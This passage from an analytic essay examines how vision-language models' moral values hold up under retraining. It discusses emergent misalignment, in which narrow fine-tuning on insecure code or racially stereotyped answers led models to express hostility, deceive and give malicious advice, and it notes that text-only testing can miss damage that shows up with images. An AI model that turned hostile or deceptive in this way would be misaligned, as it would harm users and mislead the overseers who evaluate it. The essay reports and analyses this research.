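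The same intervention could test the modality gap in moral decisions that Yang and colleagues measured. A tester would compute the average drift between photographs and matching descriptions, subtract it while the model processes the kerb photograph, and check whether the verdict moves towards the one the model gives on the description. It would also help to use the inputs from *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024), which include the original image, a blank image and a caption. If adding a blank image to a typed dilemma changes the verdict, the mere presence of an image has affected the decision.

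### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training can also change a model's behavior far outside the subject of the training. In a study first reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues trained language models only to write insecure code. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then expressed hostility to humans, gave malicious life advice and acted deceptively. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

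Gulati and Raval (2026) extended the experiment to a VLM, Gemma3-4B, in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*. They trained it on 1,500 examples, each with a photograph of a face, a leading question and a racially stereotyped answer. They then asked it 150 general questions in text and 250 about everyday photographs. Another model scored each response from 0 (harmless) to 100 (severely misaligned), and the researchers kept the worst of three responses per question.

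The average score was 41.2 on text and 70.7 on images. When the training adjusted far fewer parameters, the text score was only 1.2, close to the original model's, but the image score was still 39.1. A developer who tested that version only on text would have concluded that the training had done no damage.

The text and image sets contain different questions, so the gap between their scores may not be due to the medium alone. Training had also taught the model to make demeaning remarks about people in photographs, and everyday photographs often show people, so part of the image score may reflect that narrow habit rather than broader damage. Photographs without people, paired with matching text descriptions, would give a better estimate of how far the damage spread.

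Gulati and Raval report a score of 39.12, with a margin of 1.51, for training in which only a tenth of the examples were harmful. They give exactly the same figures for the version with fewer adjustable parameters, which suggests a copying error, so the claim needs checking.

Later work has questioned how robust emergent misalignment is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in language models but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour. They found that models with similar overall rates of bad behaviour could behave very differently, and they warn that common tests can mistake a loss of ability for misalignment. So a tester should check that a retrained VLM can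 still describe the kerb scene before concluding that it has lost its concern for children.

### What ease of retraining shows

Several studies, including *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), have found that a little further training, even on harmless data, can weaken a text model's refusals. Critics may take this as proof that the model never had the values its behaviour suggested.

If a value is a disposition, a model's behavior after retraining is weak evidence about what it was disposed to do before, because retraining changes the weights that hold its tendencies. In the same way, a glass that a manufacturer toughens by heating and cooling was still fragile before the treatment.

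People's values change with experience too. Someone who becomes a parent may start to care about road safety, and years in a brutal workplace can make a kind person callous, but we wouldn't conclude that the earlier kindness was fake. People do usually have some chance to reflect on an experience and resist its influence, while training adjusts a model's weights whether or not the examples contain a good reason to change. The difference is one of degree, though, since people also pick up habits from those around them without noticing.

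How easily retraining changes a value shows how long the value is likely to last in use. A shop that trains a VLM on pictures of its shelves can't assume that earlier moral tests still apply to the new model. Ease of retraining can also show how a tendency is connected to others. If a few hundred examples about stock levels changed a model's verdicts on crying children, those verdicts would depend on something unrelated to children. If only examples that excused cruelty had that effect, the value would be more stable. A tester could check by training one copy of the model on neutral examples and another on the same number of examples that excuse cruelty.

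How easily good behaviour returns is also informative. Gulati and Raval trained their misaligned model further on harmless examples from an unrelated area, and its misalignment score on images fell from 70.7 to 40.8. Those examples did not address the original harm, so the good behaviour may have been suppressed rather than erased. But harmless examples might also teach a blander style that earns lower scores. Rao and colleagues found that apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length.

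A model can lose a behaviour without losing the knowledge behind it. In OLMo-3, the internal representation of moral content formed during pre-training. Its cosine similarity with the final pre-training version was 0.869 after 1,000 steps and 0.999 by the end. Fine-tuning rotated it by about 40 degrees, and later stages left it almost unchanged. The mechanism for refusal appeared mostly after pre-training. When Reblitz-Richardson disabled that mechanism, the model's scores on moral judgement hardly changed (0.73 and 0.75).

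So a model can stop refusing and still distinguish right from wrong in text, though that knowledge alone doesn't show that it still values anything. The question is more open for VLMs, since searches found no study that retrained a model on harmless images and compared its moral judgments of images before and after.
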